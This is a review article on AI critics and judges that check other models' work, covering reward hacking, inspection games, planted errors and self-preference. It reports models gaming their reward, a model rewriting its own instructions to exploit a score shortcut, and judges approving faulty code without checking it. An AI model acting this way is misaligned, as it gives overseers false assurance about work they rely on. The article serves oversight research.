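# AI critics that check other AI systems' work: does review make the generator do better work, and does the checker verify it?

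## What it means for one AI to check another's work

In AI review, one AI model checks another model's work before a person or program accepts it. The work might be an answer, a proof, software or a research report. Developers use AI review mainly because models write more than people have time to read. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's code. By October 2025, the same system was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

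The benefit of review depends on whether the model under review does better work because of it or only gets better at winning approval, and on whether the reviewing model examines the work or passes it on trust. Researchers can study whether these models care about quality only as a question about behaviour, which leaves open whether the models have any feelings about their work.

Suppose a company asks a model for a function, a short piece of code that takes a list of meeting-room bookings and a requested time and returns whether the room is free. The model that writes the function is the *generator*. A second model reads the function and objects that it reports a clash when a new request starts at 10:00, just as another meeting ends, although the instructions allow back-to-back meetings. This model is a *critic*, because it writes objections for someone else to weigh. The *judge* is the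 model or person that decides whether the company accepts the function. *Checker* covers both critics and judges. The simplest arrangement has no critic, and the judge reads only the function. At OpenAI, the reviewing model is a critic and the developers are the judges, who change their code after about 53% of its comments.

### Filtering and rewarding

A review can act as a filter. The generator writes ten versions of the booking function, the judge discards the ones it marks as faulty, and the company uses one of the rest. The company may get a better function this way, but the generator model does not change. Nor does it change when it repairs the function in response to the critic's objection.

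In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied the filtering arrangement with 37 models. The generator keeps producing answers until the checker accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the user's chance of receiving a right answer equals the share of accepted answers that are right. Lu and colleagues define the *verifier gain* as that share minus the generator's unaided accuracy. If 90% of all the generator's functions are right and 95% of the accepted ones are right, the gain is five percentage points.

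A review can also supply a reward for training, which teaches the generator to write more of whatever the judge approves. If the judge tends to approve functions with long, confident comments, training will produce long, confident comments, whether or not the code improves. Training against a judge with this weakness makes faults more common, whereas using the same judge only as a filter lets through faults that the generator would have made anyway. *Best-of-n* filtering has a similar effect to training, though it leaves the generator unchanged. The judge scores n outputs and the user keeps the highest-scoring one, which favours outputs that exploit the judge's errors. Researchers therefore use it as a stand-in for training that takes less compute.

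Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a model on a judge's verdicts. The generator makes several attempts at a task, each attempt gets a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the generator writes eight booking functions, the algorithm in its basic form receives eight scores with no explanations. If the judge misses a fault and gives a function a high score, training therefore reinforces that function just as it would a correct one with the same score. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward by exploiting errors in the grading instead of doing the task well.

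In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or *RLAIF*, a model's judgment supplies the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes two ways to do this. The AI judge can repeatedly pick the better of two outputs, and developers train a separate scoring model on those choices. Or the judge can score each output directly, for example from 1 to 10. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues had the judge vote eight times on each solution, so that six votes in favour gave a reward of 0.75. They used a *frozen judge*, which stays the same while the other models train against it. RLAIF works for tasks with no automatic test, such as judging whether a report is clear. But an AI judge tends to repeat its mistakes, so a flaw in its standards passes steadily into the generator. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning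 for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias", and human feedback as the opposite.

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or *RLVR*, an automatic test of correctness supplies the reward, which is usually 1 or 0. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. The test might run the booking function on prepared inputs, compare a mathematical answer with a reference answer, or pass a formal proof to a proof checker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names only one way this can fail, which is that an output can pass the test without being right. For example, a booking function that mishandles back-to-back meetings can pass if no test contains them. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out conditions under which the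 reward rises while correctness falls. They also showed that the observations available during RLVR are in general not enough to detect the wrong answers that the test accepts, so someone has to audit answers separately. Many qualities, such as whether the next programmer can read the function, have no automatic test.

Researchers also often study debate and consultancy. In *debate*, opposing models argue before a judge, who decides between them or rules on the work. Kenton and colleagues used a generator and a critic, and gave the critic a reward of 1 − r when the generator's reward was r, which is one of several ways to reward a critic. Theorists have also proved guarantees for idealised forms of debate. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer with no opponent. In some experiments, the consultant had to defend an assigned answer, even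 a wrong one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the consultant defend the answer it had produced, which is a fairer comparison.

### Why checking is often easier than producing

Using one AI to check another's work depends on the hope that checking a function takes less skill than writing it. Researchers call this difference the *generator-verifier gap*. *The Future of Facts* (2026) links it to older distinctions in psychology, between recalling a name and recognising it, and in computer science, between finding a solution and checking one. For example, it is hard to find the prime factors of a large number but easy to multiply them together to check the answer. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives a similar account of long arguments, in which the generator has to discover a whole chain of steps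 that fit together, whereas the checker follows an existing one.

The booking function shows why a critic might help even a judge that could not have written the code. The generator has to get every case right, but the critic needs to find only one that goes wrong, and the judge then has to try only that case. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, built an early system on the idea that verifying a bug is easier than finding it. When the critic raises no objection, however, the judge has no specific case to check. To confirm that the function has no faults, somebody still has to cover all the inputs, because it could fail on any input left unchecked.

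Some direct evidence indicates that models check work better than they produce it. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models graded the steps of their own answers to hard mathematics problems, and human annotators decided which steps were right. The models graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Part of that margin could arise without any skill at checking, though, because a model that gets only 30% of its steps right could grade 70% of them correctly by rejecting every step.

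Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem by having a model choose the better of two of its own answers to the same question. The chosen answers were generally better than its average answer. On summaries, the model's judgment of whether an answer had flaws was a better guide than the objections it wrote, and this gap remained in larger models. A model may therefore be able to tell that an answer is poor without being able to name the fault, which limits what a critic can offer a judge.

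Checking can also take less computation than generating. Trębacz and colleagues gave OpenAI's reviewer a small fraction of the computation that the generator had used, and it still found a large share of the known serious bugs. As they reduced its computation, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The test set contained only bugs that people had already identified, so it could not measure how well the reviewer finds bugs that everyone missed.

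The advantage shrinks or disappears when checking requires solving the problem again. If a generator names the year of an obscure treaty, the answer has no steps to check, so the checker has to know the year already. Lu and colleagues found smaller gains on such factual questions than on mathematics and logic puzzles, and the smallest gains when a model checked its own answers. Checking is also hard when a claim involves every alternative. Anyone can add up the length of a delivery route, but *Hallucination Stations* (2025) points out that confirming it is the shortest means comparing it with the other routes, unless a mathematical shortcut rules them out. Ten cities can be connected by 181,440 different routes.

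Models checking an answer sometimes solve the problem again even when they might not need to. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, read cases in which checkers had rejected correct answers and found that the checkers tended to write their own solution first and compare the answer with it. When their own solution was wrong, they rejected the correct answer for disagreeing with it. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake.

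Wrong answers from a stronger generator can be harder to catch. One checker that Zhou and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a much stronger one. The strong generator's wrong answers were more internally consistent, with an early mistake carried through to the end. The percentages will be different for newer models, but the explanation isn't specific to these older ones.

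### Counting a checker's mistakes

A checker makes a *false acceptance* when it approves incorrect work, such as the booking function that refuses back-to-back meetings, and a *false rejection* when it rejects correct work. To count these errors, researchers need *ground truth*, the correct verdict as established by tests, reference answers or a proof checker.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a checker catches errors. If 90 of 100 functions are right and 10 are wrong, a checker that approves everything is correct 90% of the time but catches none of the wrong ones. A checker that catches 8 of the 10 wrong functions but also rejects 12 right ones is only 86% accurate, though it is plainly more useful.

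| | Approves everything | Rejects 20 functions |
|---|---|---|
| Right functions accepted | 90 | 78 |
| False rejections | 0 | 12 |
| False acceptances | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong functions rejected | 0 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 86% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0 | 0.5 |

The last two measures correct for this. An F1 score for the wrong functions is high only if the checker catches most of them and most of the functions it rejects are wrong. *Macro-F1* averages that score with the matching score for the right functions, so the 10 wrong functions count as much as the 90 right ones. The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) measures how closely the verdicts match the truth, from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (always right). *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) shows that a checker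 that always gives the majority answer gets an MCC of 0, however high its accuracy. Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1, partly because judges in consultancy tend to agree with the generator. Kenton and colleagues track MCC through training and treat a fall in it as the sign of reward hacking.

Neither measure shows which kind of mistake does more harm, because that depends on how the checker is used. Elasky and colleagues argue that in training, a false acceptance teaches the generator that flawed work is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds a reward that good work had earned. In daily use, false alarms waste people's time until they stop reading the reviews. Trębacz and colleagues therefore tune the two kinds of checker differently. Checks during training flag as many potential mistakes as possible. The deployed reviewer should comment only when the likely benefit outweighs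 the reader's time and the likely harm from a false alarm, and OpenAI accepts that the reviewer will miss some bugs as a result.

### Observable tests

To tell whether review improves a generator's work, researchers have to measure that work by something other than the judge's approval. For the booking function, they could use hidden tests that were not used in training. If approval rises but results on the hidden tests don't improve, the generator has learned to win approval. Kenton and colleagues used their reference answers only for measurement, not in RLAIF training. Without a critic, the reward rose while the share of right answers fell. They compared only final answers, so a right answer reached by bad reasoning still counted as right.

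The generator should also do better work when no checker is present. To test this, researchers can give the trained generator a new function to write, with no mention of a review and no chance to revise, and run the hidden tests on the result. If its work improves only when a critic finds its faults, people who use the generator alone won't get the improvement.

A checker verifies work by doing something that could change its verdict, such as running the booking function on a back-to-back request, recomputing a step, or trying out the critic's example. Approving work without doing anything that could have revealed a fault is *rubber-stamping*, even if the checker first describes the code at length. When the work happens to be right, rubber-stamping can look exactly like careful review. Elasky and colleagues looked for the difference in the judges' written reasoning and found that some judges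 checked the critic's claim while others only summarised it.

A more direct method is the *planted error*, in which a researcher inserts a known fault into a sound function and submits both versions to the checker. If the checker approves the faulty version as often as the sound one, its approval is no evidence that the fault is absent, however thorough the review seems. Ordinary use seldom provides this comparison. OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding model, and 46% of those comments lead to a change in the code, but neither figure measures how many bugs the reviewer missed.

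## The incentives to do the work well and to check it

Writing a function carefully takes effort, and so does checking it. The generator gains nothing from that effort if a carelessly written function would pass anyway, and the checker gains nothing if the function is almost certainly right. Game theorists study this problem as an *inspection game*, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone else is following the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control in the 1960s and surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. The theory treats both sides as players that weigh effort against reward, which describes language models only in part.

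### The inspection game

Suppose the generator can write the booking function carefully, which lowers its payoff by c, or carelessly, which doesn't. It receives R if the company accepts the function. The checker can examine the function, which lowers its payoff by k, or approve it without looking, and it receives a bonus of b for each fault it catches. For simplicity, assume careful work is always right, careless work is always faulty, and an examination always finds the fault. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice.

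With c = 2, R = 10, k = 1 and b = 5, the two sides earn the following amounts:

| | Checker examines | Checker approves without looking |
|---|---|---|
| Careful generator | generator 8, checker −1 | generator 8, checker 0 |
| Careless generator | generator 0, checker 4 | generator 10, checker 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the checker always examines the work, the generator does better by being careful, since it gets 8 instead of 0. The checker then finds nothing and would be better off by 1 if it stopped examining. But once it stops, the generator gets 10 instead of 8 by being careless, and examining becomes worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each side chooses at random and neither can gain by changing how often it makes each choice.

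Let q be the probability that the checker examines a function. A careful generator earns R − c whatever the checker does. A careless one earns R only when the checker doesn't look, which comes to (1 − q)R on average. The generator will vary its choice only if the two amounts are equal:

R − c = (1 − q)R, so q = c/R.

Now let p be the probability that the generator is careless. Examining a function earns the checker pb − k on average, and not looking earns it 0. The checker will vary its choice only if these are equal:

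pb − k = 0, so p = k/b.

In the example, the generator is careless with a probability of 20%, and the checker looks with a probability of 20%. A faulty function gets through when the generator is careless and the checker doesn't look, which happens for 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of functions.

Doubling R to 20 leaves the generator careless as often as before in equilibrium, but the checker examines only 10% of functions, so the share of functions that are both faulty and accepted rises to 18%. With more to lose, the generator would always work carefully if the checker kept examining 20% of functions. But the checker would then find nothing, so it examines less often, until the generator does equally well whether it is careful or careless. The generator's rate of carelessness depends only on the checker's payoffs, because it settles where the checker does equally well whether or not it examines. Doubling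 b instead would halve carelessness to 10% and cut the share of faulty, accepted functions to 8%.

Tsebelis (1989) drew the same conclusion about crime in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, arguing that harsher penalties change how often the police enforce the law but not the crime rate. According to Tsebelis, people expect otherwise because they treat an opponent who reacts to them like the weather, which does not. In the booking example, fining the generator 10 for each fault the checker catches has the same effect as doubling R. Tsebelis's result does not hold in every game, as Weissing and Ostrom (1991) pointed out in reply, but it did hold in Kirstein's model of doping in sport, where monitoring is imperfect.

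The result also depends on the checker being free to check less. Suppose the company announces that it will examine 25% of functions, and keeps to that rate even when it finds nothing. Careful work then earns the generator 8 and careless work 7.5, so the generator is always careful. A higher R now helps, because at R = 20 any rate above 10% is enough. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) covers inspectors who commit to a random schedule like this. In its analysis, the other side obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. A company can keep such a commitment by having ordinary software pick functions at random and run hidden tests on them. If the software sends the functions to a model instead, it can guarantee that the model receives them but not that the model checks them.

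### Why a checker stops looking when faults are rare

With the numbers above, the checker profits from examining a function only if more than 20% of functions are faulty. Suppose the generator is skilled enough that only 2% are. Examining a function then earns the checker 0.02 × 5 − 1 = −0.9 on average, so it approves everything, including the faulty functions. To make checking worthwhile, the company would have to pay more than 50 for each fault found.

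Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) described a similar problem in cryptocurrencies and named it the *verifier's dilemma*. The computers that maintain a cryptocurrency's shared record, known as miners, race to add the next block of transactions and win a reward. They are also supposed to check one another's blocks, but receive no reward for doing so. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) explain in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* that a miner falls behind in the race if it checks a block that takes a lot of computation to verify, but if it skips the check, it risks building on an invalid block and losing its reward. If almost all blocks are valid, a miner that skips the check seldom loses its reward. Teutsch and Reitwießner attribute a split in Bitcoin's record in July 2015 to this dilemma.

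The same arithmetic can apply when developers train a checker by reinforcement learning. Suppose the checker earns 1 for a right verdict and loses 0.05 for the extra text that a careful examination requires. If 2% of the functions are faulty, a checker that approves everything averages 0.98, while one that examines every function and is always right averages 0.95. Training would favour the checker that approves everything, even though nobody intended to reward that.

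A second checker could monitor the first, but somebody would then have to make sure that the second one does its job. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) studied chains of guardians who care only about their own payoffs and can make private deals with their neighbours to avoid punishment. Monitoring fails in such a chain unless rewards or punishments can grow without limit.

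### Planted errors

Another remedy is to make sure that there are faults to find. Teutsch and Reitwießner designed Truebit, a market in which customers pay strangers' computers to carry out long calculations. To get other strangers to check the results, Truebit pays for bugs and makes sure that some exist. Paying for each check would let a checker take the money without looking, and few people would search for bugs that they didn't expect to exist.

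In about one task in 1,000, Truebit forces the computer that did the calculation to submit a wrong answer, and a checker that reports it wins a jackpot. The computer prepares both a right and a wrong answer, and random numbers determine which one it submits. Checkers decide whether to challenge the answer before they learn whether an error was forced. The customer still receives the right answer afterwards. Because forced errors are rare, each jackpot has to cover the cost of about 1,000 checks. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated that customers would pay a tax of 5 to 50 times the cost of the calculation.

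Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, worked out a general version. An employer wants a monitor to watch a worker but cannot see whether the monitor is looking. The employer occasionally tells the worker in secret to shirk, and makes the monitor's pay depend on whether its reports match those instructions. A monitor that doesn't look cannot know what to report. These instructions can be rare, so the worker still behaves almost exactly as the employer wants.

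For the booking functions, suppose the company secretly inserts a fault into 25% of the functions it sends to the checker, and restores the original code before anyone uses it. Even if the generator is never careless, examining a function now earns the checker 0.25 × 5 − 1 = 0.25 on average, so the checker examines every function and the generator no longer gains by being careless. With faults planted in only 10% of functions, the generator can be careless in about 11% of the rest, instead of 20%, before examining becomes worthwhile for the checker. The company can also plant fewer faults and raise b, the reward for finding one. If b is 100, any share above 1% is enough. In training, a reward is only a number, so raising b costs the developer no money.

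The company also needs a penalty for false alarms. Otherwise, the checker could reject every function without examining them and earn 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 on average, five times what it earns by examining them. For examining to earn more, the company has to deduct more than about 1.33 for each correct function that the checker rejects. In Truebit, a checker that raises a false alarm forfeits a deposit.

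Planted errors fail if the checker can tell them apart from ordinary work, because it can then examine only the planted ones. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system in which separate computers run language models and verify one another's results, guards against this by sending test requests and live requests through the same interface in the same format. Planted errors are harder to hide in code, because a clumsy edit may stand out from its surroundings even to a checker that hasn't tested the function.

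Planted errors must also resemble the generator's real faults. If every planted error made the booking function mishandle back-to-back meetings, a checker could win every bonus by testing that one case. Planted bugs used to train critics carry the same risk. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) reports a model learning such a shortcut. In the paper's text-based game, two models each choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Either model can pay a fee to find out which of its partner's options is unsafe, and then post a warning. In the standard version, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, although the instructions did not mention this.

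Using an optimisation method, the model Muse Spark 1.1 reviewed its past attempts and rewrote its own instructions to raise its score. The rate at which both partners chose correctly rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate of paid checks fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. Under the new instructions, the model treated the highest-value option as unsafe and picked the next one. When Malenfant removed the link between value and danger, the model succeeded 12.5% of the time with the new instructions and 89.1% with the original ones. When the lowest-value option was the unsafe one, it succeeded 0% of the time with the new instructions and 100% with the original ones.

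Another approach is to require checkers to submit something they could not produce without doing the work. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes replacing forced errors with several participants who each submit their own result, with a dispute procedure when the results differ. This suits calculations with a single right output, but it is less useful for judging whether a report is clear, because two honest reviewers may disagree.

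### How well the game fits language models

The game assumes that a model has some reason to save effort. A language model has no wages or free time to protect, so that reason has to come from somewhere else. A developer may limit the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model can produce, or penalize long outputs during training. Earlier training may also have left the model with a habit of answering briefly. These all affect how much the model writes, which is only loosely related to how carefully it works, since a review that only describes the code can be as long as one that tests it.

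Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, treated effort as a choice of model and token budget. Their agent receives a share of the value of its answers and pays for the tokens. Accuracy climbs quickly with the first useful tokens and then levels off. If the agent's share is too small, even those first tokens cost more than they earn, so the agent uses none. In one test on mathematics problems, the agent switched from a small Llama model to a larger, more expensive one when its share reached about 41%, whereas the theory had predicted about 37%.

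The agent in that test was a simple learning algorithm that observed its payoff after every round. When Sreenivas and Larson had a strong language model make the decisions instead, it broadly chose the right model but not the right budget. Their theory may therefore fit a company that sells AI work, or a model during training, better than it fits a model following a prompt.

A developer who only prompts a checker can promise it five points for each fault, but the model never receives any points and its parameters don't change. The promise may still affect its behaviour, as another of Malenfant's experiments shows. A model could take a reward of 0.35 for its own task, or give that up and pay a fee for a check that protected its partner. Malenfant varied both the fee and the model's share of the benefit to the pair. At a fee of 0.10, for example, checking served the model's own interest only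 if its share exceeded 45%. GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule closely, never checking when its share was just below the threshold and always checking when it was just above.

Anthropic's models were less self-interested. Fable 5 paid for the check in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%, although both had answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In some of their written explanations, they acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first. This willingness did not carry over to the full game, in which Fable 5 played with another model instead of a scripted partner. It checked 55.6% of the time when checking was free and 5.6% when the fee was 0.15. Human workers also vary. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports a field experiment in which a significant fraction of employees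 shirked more when their employer monitored them less, while many others did not change their behavior.

Evidence on mixed equilibria is less favourable to the analogy. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six models on a two-option game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. Foster raised the first player's prize for matching on one option. In equilibrium, that player should still choose each option half the time, just as the generator should be no more careful when R doubles. But when the models could reason before answering, they favoured the option with the larger prize. At the highest prize they chose it in 95% to 99.7% of replies, much as human players had in an earlier experiment. The prizes existed only in the prompt and each game lasted one round, so the experiment cannot rule out that models move towards equilibrium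 when training rewards them repeatedly. But it gives little reason to expect Tsebelis's result from models that a developer has only prompted.

The models were also poor at acting randomly. When Foster told them to choose one option with a stated probability, such as 10%, they almost always chose the more likely option. A checker told to examine one function in ten at random might therefore examine none. When shown their earlier choices, most of the models alternated or filled quotas, which an opponent could learn to predict. A tool that supplied random numbers brought their choices within about three percentage points of the stated probabilities, on average. A developer who wants random inspections should have software choose the functions.

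Two other recent papers change what the players can do. In *Verification Required* (2026), one model tries to persuade another, which can pay to verify some of the claims and must weigh accuracy against that cost. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) considers an operator that reviews an agent's tasks in blocks and restricts the agent's access if any task in a block triggers a warning. In one example, each task has a 40% chance of triggering a warning, so a block of five leads to a restriction 92% of the time. The threat of restriction deters an agent only if its training has made it act to keep its access.

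The game also assumes two independent players, but developers often use the same model in both roles. Training for one role then changes parameters that the other role uses. In the extreme case, training rewards the model for the sum of both payoffs. The best outcome in the table above is then a careless generator with a checker that approves without looking, for a total of 10, compared with 8 for a careful generator with the same checker. Developers can avoid this by scoring each role separately, but the model still has the same knowledge in both roles.

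If a model wrongly believes that back-to-back meetings clash, it may write that fault into the booking function and then approve it after a careful examination. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when they asked AI agents to write programs that check solutions to a task. The agents' own tests missed mistakes in these programs, partly because the solutions they tested on contained the same mistaken assumptions. Suppose an examination in the inspection game finds only half of the faults. The checker has to examine 40% of functions to keep the generator indifferent between doing the work well and not, and examining is worthwhile only if at least 40% of functions are faulty. The share of functions that are both faulty and accepted doubles, from 16% to 32%.

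## Why checkers approve work they have not verified

A checker can approve a faulty booking function because it never tested the code, or because it makes the same mistake as the generator about what the code should do. More effort would help only in the first case.

### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues measured how often judges do their own checking, using five pairs of models. In each pair, the weaker model judged whether the stronger model's answer was right. Three pairs worked on 976 competition programming problems with hidden tests, from the CodeContests+ collection. The other two worked on the 120 puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. In both cases, software could determine whether an answer was right. Some judges were much weaker than the models they judged. For example, Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5%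 of the puzzles on its own, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%.

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy. In debate, the stronger model also played the critic, which decided whether the answer was right and argued for that view. Many earlier experiments required one side to oppose the other, but this critic was free to agree, so its disagreement gave the judge some evidence about the answer. The judge could always see the whole problem and answer, so the critic couldn't help by revealing hidden information.

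Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 0.07 to 0.16 in three of the five pairs and made no measurable difference in the other two. The table also gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did some of its own checking. The ranges cover versions of each format with and without the later speeches.

| Generator and critic / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding the critic | Judge verified, no critic | Judge verified, with critic |
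|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

In the three pairs that improved, the critic mainly reduced false acceptances. With Gemini, false acceptances fell from 18.3% of all verdicts in consultancy to 8.3% in debate, and false rejections stayed below 1%.

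The generator's defence of its own work had the opposite effect, making wrong answers more convincing to the judge. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer to a puzzle, 16.0% of its verdicts were false acceptances, compared with 27.7% when it had also read the generator's arguments. The arguments did help it recognise correct answers, with false rejections falling from 21.0% to 2.5%.

Extra text alone doesn't explain the critic's benefit. In both Qwen pairs, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two consultants, each defending its own answer. Macro-F1 did not change detectably in the larger pair and fell by 5.6 points in the smaller one.

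The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. To measure this, Elasky and colleagues treated the critic's agreement or disagreement with each answer as a verdict, then compared those verdicts with the ones a judge gave after seeing only the answer. The critic did better than the judge in the three pairs where it helped. It did slightly worse in the gpt-oss pair and was only 0.7 points ahead in the smaller Qwen pair.

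The generator-verifier gap, meaning how much better a model is at checking answers than at producing them, did not predict which pairs would gain. In all five pairs, the stronger model solved 60–74% of problems but judged 76–91% of answers correctly. A critic's skill at checking is therefore useful only if it exceeds what the judge could do alone.

When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the 35B model as judge of the same transcripts in the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy and stayed at about 0.84 in debate. The critic's benefit shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the new judge could already find most of what the critic pointed out.

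### Testing an objection or repeating it

A good critic doesn't help a judge that ignores its evidence. In the pairs that gained, judges treated the critic's statements as claims to check, while in the other two they tended to summarise them instead. The gpt-oss judge checked much less often after a critic had commented, even though its instructions told it to trace through the code itself and trust neither side.

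Nothing in the experiment rewarded the judge for saving effort, so the incentives of the inspection game don't directly explain the drop. The drop may instead come from a habit the judge learned in earlier training.

In one programming problem, a critic's objection led the Qwen3.5-35B judge to reject a faulty program that it accepted without the critic. The program had to build a tree, a branching structure of connected nodes, in which the sizes of all the branches added up to a requested total. For a tree of n nodes, the total can't be less than 2n − 1, but the program turned down only requests below n. Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, filled a list with tick marks and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge derived it again and tried a new case, a request for a total of 3 with three nodes.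 The program accepted the request, although the smallest possible total is 5, so the judge rejected the program.

The gpt-oss judge, by contrast, accepted a faulty program with a stated confidence of 99% despite a similar objection. The program should have printed 1 for an input of 0, but it printed 4. The critic named this exact input, though it got the program's output wrong. The judge replied with a table of checks in which a special rule in the code handled the input of 0, but the code contained no such rule.

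Elasky and colleagues also looked at how judges came to accept wrong answers. On the puzzles, the judge nearly always adopted the generator's rule and checked only whether the answer followed it, not whether the rule fitted the examples. On code, the judges in the two pairs that did not gain mostly restated the generator's claims as if that were a test.

Telling a judge to be more sceptical can make it reject correct programs. The standard instructions asked judges to build their own test of the program, and the Qwen3.5-35B judge sometimes invented bugs to satisfy them. It rejected one program that passed all ten hidden tests, citing an error that the preceding line of code prevented. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, the Qwen judge's macro-F1 in consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77. The same change made the gpt-oss judge worse, partly because more of its verdicts were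 in the wrong format. These judges could only trace programs in writing. Running the code could have shown them whether a suspected bug was real.

The later speeches, in which each side answered the other, added nothing at test time. In the three pairs that improved, the judge reached the same verdict with and without them on 94–99% of problems, so all of the improvement came from the critic's opening statement. In the smaller Qwen pair, the later speeches changed 104 rejections to acceptances and 28 acceptances to rejections, but the number of errors barely changed. Elasky and colleagues did not train any models, so later speeches might still help in training.

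One model, Claude Opus, produced the verification rates by reading the judges' written verdicts and labeling what each judge had done. No one has compared its labels with a person's. Each rate for code is based on only 51 to 89 transcripts, although the fall in the gpt-oss pair is too large to be sampling error. The rates matter because the scores alone can't show whether the successful judges checked anything. Those judges scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, as they would have if they had simply copied the critic. A more direct test would be to give judges deliberately false objections and count how many they accept.

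Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions held in the three pairs that gained and failed in the two that didn't, so the experiment can't show whether each is necessary. The pairs that gained were also the more capable ones, and the experiment could have missed gains of less than about three to five points in the other two. Still, a developer can measure both conditions on a small set of problems with known answers before relying on a critic. The result may not last if the developer then trains the models, because a judge can start to check less carefully during training.

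### Errors that models share

Researchers first studied shared errors mainly as a model's bias towards its own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines *self-preference* as a model favouring its own outputs over texts from other models or people, and *self-recognition* as its ability to tell its own outputs apart from those texts. A model can prefer its own writing without recognising it.

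A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates this legitimate preference from the harmful kind, in which a model favours its own answer even though it is objectively worse. Much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate. But when stronger models got an answer wrong, their harmful bias towards it was greater than that of weaker models. Writing out long reasoning before judging reduced this bias.

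The bias extends to related models. Lu and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers when they checked their own work or that of models from the same family, but slightly fewer when they checked answers from other families. Even across families, a checker accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled its own.

Training models to reason strengthened this pattern. In two Qwen families, it made models accept their own wrong answers more often, but made them more useful for checking other families' answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from checking their own answers because they already check themselves as they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and in 1–2% of those from older Llama and Qwen models. A model that misses an error while working may well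 miss it again when it checks the finished answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by the mistakes that models have in common. Simple agreement would be misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

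similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%. The researchers also found that models' mistakes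 became more alike as the models became more capable.

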